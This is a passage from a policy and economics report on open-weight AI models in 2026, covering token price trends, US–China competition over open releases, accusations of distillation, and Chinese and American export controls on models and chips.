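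Nobody has measured how much open models add to chip sales. The largest buyers would probably have spent most of their hundreds of billions of dollars even without open models. Not every open model helps Nvidia, since DeepSeek V4 also runs well on Huawei's chips. If Chinese models became the standard and developers tuned them for Huawei, wider use of open models could increase Huawei's sales. Nvidia therefore has a reason to want good American open models as well as many open models.

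### Whether open models make closed ones cheaper

The average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between early January and late November 2026. Cheaper new models contributed very little to the fall, according to OpenRouter's breakdown, which appears in 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

| Cause | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More reuse of stored input | 33% |
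| Customers moving to open-weight models | 28% |
| A larger share of input, which costs less than output | 16% |
| New models with lower launch prices | about 3% |

OpenRouter used a Shapley decomposition, which changes one factor at a time and averages each factor's effect over every possible order, so the results don't depend on which factor changes first.

Agents keep sending the same text, so a host can store the results of processing it and skip most of the work next time. An ordinary input token cost nearly eight times as much as a stored one, and the stored share of agents' input rose from 55% to 91%. If a stored token costs 1 unit and an ordinary one costs 8, the average cost of an input token fell 61%, from 0.55 + 0.45 × 8 = 4.15 units to 0.91 + 0.09 × 8 = 1.63, without a change in any list price. Closed companies can store these results too, so the saving does little to change the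 competition between open and closed models.

Vercel's monthly data also suggest that the average price per token depended more on which models customers bought than on changes in sellers' prices. The average rose almost 20% in May and stayed level in June, when customers bought more cheap open-weight tokens but paid about 12% more per token for closed frontier models. It fell 13.6% in July, and Vercel found that it would have been flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. It fell another 23.2% in August, according to Kitson. Anthropic's tokens cost 3.4 times the average price of all other companies' tokens in June and 4.4 times in July.

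Companies that sell closed models have made some large price cuts, but they did not cite open models as a reason. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025 and said it had made its serving software more efficient. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 that November at a third of the price of Opus 4.1 and said it wanted to bring that level of ability to more users. Companies seldom admit to cutting prices under pressure, so these statements are weak evidence that open models played no part, but the two companies were also competing with each other and with Google. Nagle and Yue found that prices within a family of models hardly moved between May and September 2025, while open models were catching up faster than before.

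Anthropic then moved in the other direction, launching Fable 5 in June 2026 at twice the price of Opus 4.8. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks Fable 5's price reached the limit of what businesses will pay, because the model made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic. On Vercel's gateway, however, it accounted for 13.2% of all spending in July, second only to Opus 4.8. Customers with hard tasks were still willing to pay, so the limit seems to depend on the work.

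Open models put more pressure on cheap, routine work. GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 model, accounted for 85% of the tokens OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway in July, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. OpenAI kept customers who might otherwise have gone to DeepSeek, but at a much lower price. Anthropic has no comparably cheap model. Its cheapest, Haiku 4.5, cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth. Customers who want to save a lot have to leave Anthropic, yet its share of spending rose from 61% in June to 65% in July.

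Open developers compete just as hard with one another in this part of the market. In August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.50 per million output tokens, and by late November it was third on OpenRouter by volume, behind two DeepSeek models. Open developers have been less willing to undercut rivals nearer the frontier. Moonshot charged half as much for K3 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and charging much less would have meant giving up revenue it badly needed.

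## 2026: how governments treat open weights as a national asset and a risk

A free model can benefit a country even when the company that made it earns almost nothing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service chatbots. If Airbnb runs the model on its own servers, Alibaba gets no money from it, but an American company has built part of its business on Chinese technology.

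In 2024 the US government's review of open weights assumed that this kind of influence would favour the United States, because the best open models were American. By 2026 the best ones were Chinese. Washington had to decide whether to encourage American open models, restrict Chinese ones, or both, while Beijing had to decide how much of its companies' best work to share with foreigners.

### What a country might gain

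Webster lists several benefits for China. Developers who build on Chinese models may think better of the country, and those who use Qwen may send more business to Chinese cloud companies. Cheap open models also threaten the high prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may appeal to the Chinese government, whose access to chips the United States has restricted. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, describes open weights as a hedge against those restrictions and a way to widen the market for Chinese AI chips. Luong adds that American companies could keep a narrow lead in ability but lose the power to set technical standards.

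The evidence is strongest for standards. Moonshot built K2 on DeepSeek's design, and another developer adopted K3's main ideas within four months of its launch. But a published design does not tie its users to China, since anyone can change it without permission.

Chip sales are the least convincing benefit for now. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Huawei can make only a fraction as many advanced chips as American factories. China is short of chips for its own laboratories, so it has few to sell abroad with its models.

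### Luong's two loops

Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open release strengthens China through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, companies publish models, other developers adapt them, and laboratories use the results to build better ones. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots run AI models and produce data that isn't available on the web, which developers use to improve the models.

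A factory that checks its products for defects needs a small vision model trained on pictures of its own production line, not a frontier model or the most advanced chips.

For the digital loop, Luong cites the growth in Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The American total rose from 213 to 622 over the same period. Developers had also published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. One of the most popular was a ByteDance model that captions videos.

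These examples show Chinese companies building on each other's work, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did. They are weaker evidence that wide use improves the original model. Luong's counts of derivatives include compressed copies, from which Alibaba learns little, and a business that adapts Qwen to its own documents can keep the result private. Moonshot's founder said in 2025 that open release did not help the company improve its base model. American laboratories can also use whatever outsiders publish.

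Luong's example of the physical loop is a factory in Guangdong where cameras supply data for AI quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, which saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. AI clearly helped the factory, but the example does not show that the factory's data improved a model anyone else uses. Luong acknowledges obstacles to sharing data. Chinese law limits what companies can do with personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

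The physical loop also does not require open release. A Chinese factory could get the same benefit from a closed Chinese model if it were cheap enough, and a German manufacturer can download Qwen and train it on data from its own production line. China's possible advantage comes from having so many factories. Open weights make AI cheaper for those factories and for their foreign competitors.

Luong's point about export controls is stronger. Limits on the chips used for frontier training will not stop a factory from running a small model. But a shortage of those chips would eventually affect factories, because the next small models would have weaker large models to learn from. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model needed R1 as a teacher, and its Qwen base took about as much compute to train as V3.

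### How much others depend on Chinese models

China's influence depends on how hard its models are to replace. Luong cites a rough estimate from a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. That is hard to reconcile with Ramp's spending data, in which only 6.1% of customers that pay for AI used a platform serving open and Chinese models. Ramp's figure excludes start-ups that run models on their own machines, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

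Governments have more reason than start-ups to worry about dependence. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they were made, 17 were built from scratch, 19 were built from an existing open-weight model, and 4 used both methods, so 23 relied at least partly on existing open weights. Those weights could have come from Meta or Mistral instead of Alibaba, so at most 23 of the 40 relied on Chinese weights. The 17 built from scratch suggest that many governments will pay heavily to avoid relying on anyone else.

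Lawfare compares Chinese open models to the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies used to enter many poorer countries. Ethiopia took years, and had to bring in a second Chinese supplier, to regain some control over a telecom network it could no longer do without.

Models are easier to replace than telecom networks. China cannot delete Qwen from a foreign server, and customers of a marketplace such as OpenRouter can switch models almost at once. But China can withhold the next model, which would matter to the many users who move quickly to new releases. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, foreign users could move to Meta's Muse Spark Open or another non-Chinese model with some loss of quality, and those who had adapted Qwen would have to adapt the new model as well.

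A closed American model can create a stronger dependence. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls. According to NCUSCR, a non-profit that promotes US-China relations, this was the first time the government had controlled a frontier model itself instead of the chips. The government later removed the controls, but foreign customers had seen that it could restrict a service they relied on.

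CFG, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. Users do depend on the developer for future updates, and they are subject to whatever it trained into the model. Luong notes that Chinese models may censor political topics, and that a US government study found DeepSeek's models more susceptible to cyber risks than comparable American ones. But access to a downloaded model is more secure than access to any closed one.

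### The American letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched K3, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter in support of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI signed a few days later.

The signatories argue that US leadership in AI depends more on using the technology across the whole economy than on having the single best model. With open weights, a business can use an efficient specialised model for routine work, pay for a frontier model only when it needs one, and keep control of its data. They also want competition among developers, so that a few companies do not control AI. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature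 restrictions".

Most of these benefits come from using open weights, whoever publishes them. An American hospital saves as much with a Chinese model as with an American one of the same price and quality. An argument for American open models in particular must also show that restrictions at home would leave American businesses building on Chinese models, with the risks of censorship, hidden flaws and withheld updates. The signatories warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas, but they do not describe those risks. Some signatories also benefit from Chinese models. Hugging Face, for example, hosts them, and Nvidia sells chips to run them.

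Anthropic did not sign the letter, as Willison (2026) pointed out, and published its own position three days later. In it, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US" and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The letter's argument against prohibition therefore makes the two sides look further apart than they are.

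Amodei's two worries call for different policies. The Chinese army could use a powerful Chinese model whether or not the developer published it, and publication would at least let American analysts examine it. The worry about military use is therefore a reason to restrict chips and distillation, but has little bearing on open release. The worry about misuse applies to open models from every country, including American ones such as Meta's.

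### Accusations of distillation

The letter also defends distillation, which surprised Willison. The signatories call it a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. They want the government to deal with unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

They had an immediate reason to raise the subject, because two days earlier, Gupta reports, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had declared that "open source is not open season on American IP". Bessent threatened to punish covert, industrial-scale distillation with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the White House also accused Moonshot of large-scale theft from American companies.

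The letter's signatories named no Chinese company and conceded that unlawful extraction would be a legitimate concern. CEPA overstates their position when it describes them as rejecting the charge that Kimi is based on stolen material.

Bessent also said that officials had found watermarks from American language models in several Chinese systems. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies where a text came from. A Chinese model that reproduces one probably learned from text that an American model wrote, but its developer could have collected that text from ordinary web pages. DeepSeek gave this explanation for V3. A watermark that an American company had put only in its answers to suspicious accounts would be much stronger evidence of deliberate copying, but Gupta does not distinguish between the two kinds of watermark.

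On 21 October, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The dispute affects how much credit China should get for its open models. If most of their ability comes from distilling American models, American companies' spending supports part of China's reputation, and a crackdown could end that support. If distillation contributes less, as Taboga's argument about long tasks suggests, a crackdown would slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

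### Weights that nobody can recall

The main security objection to open weights is that release is permanent, while removing a model's safeguards takes little effort, as CFG notes. The letter's signatories concede the loss of control and add that modified versions are hard to trace. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, but then nobody can refuse a criminal who wants to use it.

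The signatories reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's reliance on an open model after its break-in supports this argument. But a programme for approved users could also give defenders such a model without giving it to attackers. Tiered release, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses for advanced open-weight models, is an attempt at such a compromise.

Supporters of open release also argue that rivals will publish an equally strong model anyway. This is a good defence of releases like Meta's Muse Spark Open, which gave attackers little they did not already have because K3 and GLM-5.3 were available and better. The argument is weak for a company whose model is well ahead of every open one. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind at cyber tasks. If that gap persists, a leading company that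 keeps its best model closed gives defenders that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar.

K3, the best open model when Moonshot published it, is a harder case. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max within weeks, which seems to support the argument that a rival would have done the same. But Alibaba had kept its largest models closed until K3 succeeded, so Moonshot's release may have helped cause Alibaba's.

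The argument is also weaker if governments act together. If only the United States or China restricts open weights, it may just lose the market to the other, but if both held back models above some level of danger, no one else would have an equally strong model to publish. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. This would at least give them somewhere to discuss such a limit.

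### Xi's speech and the debate in Beijing

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and some Americans expected it to. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote the day after K3's launch that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released openly.

On the same day, 17 July, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against treating this as a full endorsement of open weights. The phrase about openness dates from a Chinese plan from 2017, before today's large language models existed. Xi then said that AI must be secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government had not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

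Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the report (cited in Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026).

Beijing was also worried about losing companies. Manus, a start-up that had developed its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and Manus abandoned it in August. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes the July talks as part of the same effort to tighten control over technology firms.

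Webster suggests that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could plausibly lead Beijing to stop open releases. British and American testers had found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, which may be why Beijing let Moonshot publish it. Fear of dissidents is an unlikely reason to stop releases, because the state watches online communication closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

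### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence or core government work.

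Less sensitive models would need a licence. According to 南风窗, these include any model trained on "important data", a broader legal category, and any model that meets one of three conditions:

| Condition | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | probably no open one |
| at least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, Ernie 5.0 |
| among the ten most capable in the world | DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others |

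Open models are well below the compute condition's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. K3 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of that, and Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit. The third condition matters much more for China's reputation, because ranking among the world's best models makes an open release impressive.

The draft is lenient toward open releases, however. China's commerce ministry said it would not control technology that is already public, which exempts the published versions of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4 Pro. A company that wants to publish a new restricted model would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and APIs. Installing an unpublished restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, with easier terms if the servers belonged to the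 Chinese company.

These rules would most restrict a company that wanted to license a closed model, such as Baidu's Ernie 5.0, to a foreign cloud provider. The company would find it easier to publish the weights or sell access from its own machines. The controls could therefore encourage some open releases, although many people feared they would discourage them.

An automatic licence still gives the ministry notice of a release, and the ministry could later make the licence harder to get. CNAS's commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* says the draft signals a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The shift is only potential because the published terms favour open release over other ways of transferring a model abroad.

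The early evidence also points to continued openness. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, a requirement that lasts until the final list takes effect. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with state television as saying that, within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion that week, so its investors were apparently not alarmed. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became public around this time.

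The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. If it does so promptly, the licence will apply mainly to models near the frontier.

### Chips and the pace of Chinese releases

American policy may limit Chinese open models more than Chinese policy does. The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese laboratories could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026, a new US rule made this harder. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

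Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But a licence requirement may leave some access in place.

Longer gaps between releases would put Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model were as good as before. K3 was about three months behind the best closed models at launch. With a new model every six months, Moonshot's best model would be three months behind on release day and nine months behind just before its replacement, or six on average. With a new model every twelve months, it would be three to fifteen months behind, or nine on average. If a model counts as new for three months, Moonshot would also have a new model on the market for only a quarter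 of the year instead of half.

Better methods are more valuable to a Chinese laboratory when chips are scarce. A company that can buy as many chips as it likes will pay no more for a threefold efficiency gain than the price of three times as many chips, but a company that cannot get more chips at any price does not have the option of buying them instead. For example, the shortage led DeepSeek to work on how data moves between its H800 chips.

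A shortage of compute also limits how much a laboratory can gain from those methods. Suppose a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and cannot add any more, while both improve their methods at the same rate. The table uses the two sets of growth rates from the earlier examples.

| Time since the follower's compute stopped growing | Lag if leader's compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold | Lag if leader's compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold |
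|---|---|---|
| start | 11 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 18 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 25 months | 17 months |

In the first case, the follower would have to improve its methods twelvefold a year, four times as fast as the leader, to keep the gap from growing, and the leader could copy any methods the follower published. Methods that work better at larger scale would make the follower's position even worse. K3's history is consistent with this, since extra compute probably contributed more to its improvement over K2 than better methods did.

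A complete freeze is an extreme assumption, because Chinese companies can still buy chips from Huawei and may keep some foreign access. But the difference in resources is large. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was $98 billion.

CEPA concludes that computing power will decide the contest now that Chinese and American models are close. Just Security argues against relying on chokepoints like this, calling it a strategy for "a world that no longer exists". The calculation supports CEPA's view on who reaches the frontier first, but it matters less for the many businesses that are content with a cheap model from last year. China could keep supplying those businesses even if its laboratories fell further behind.

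Distillation can replace some of the missing compute. If it gives a threefold gain, it cuts the one-year lag in the first case from 18 months to about 12. American restrictions on chips and on distillation would do more together than either would alone, because a laboratory that lost its foreign chips would depend more on American teacher models.
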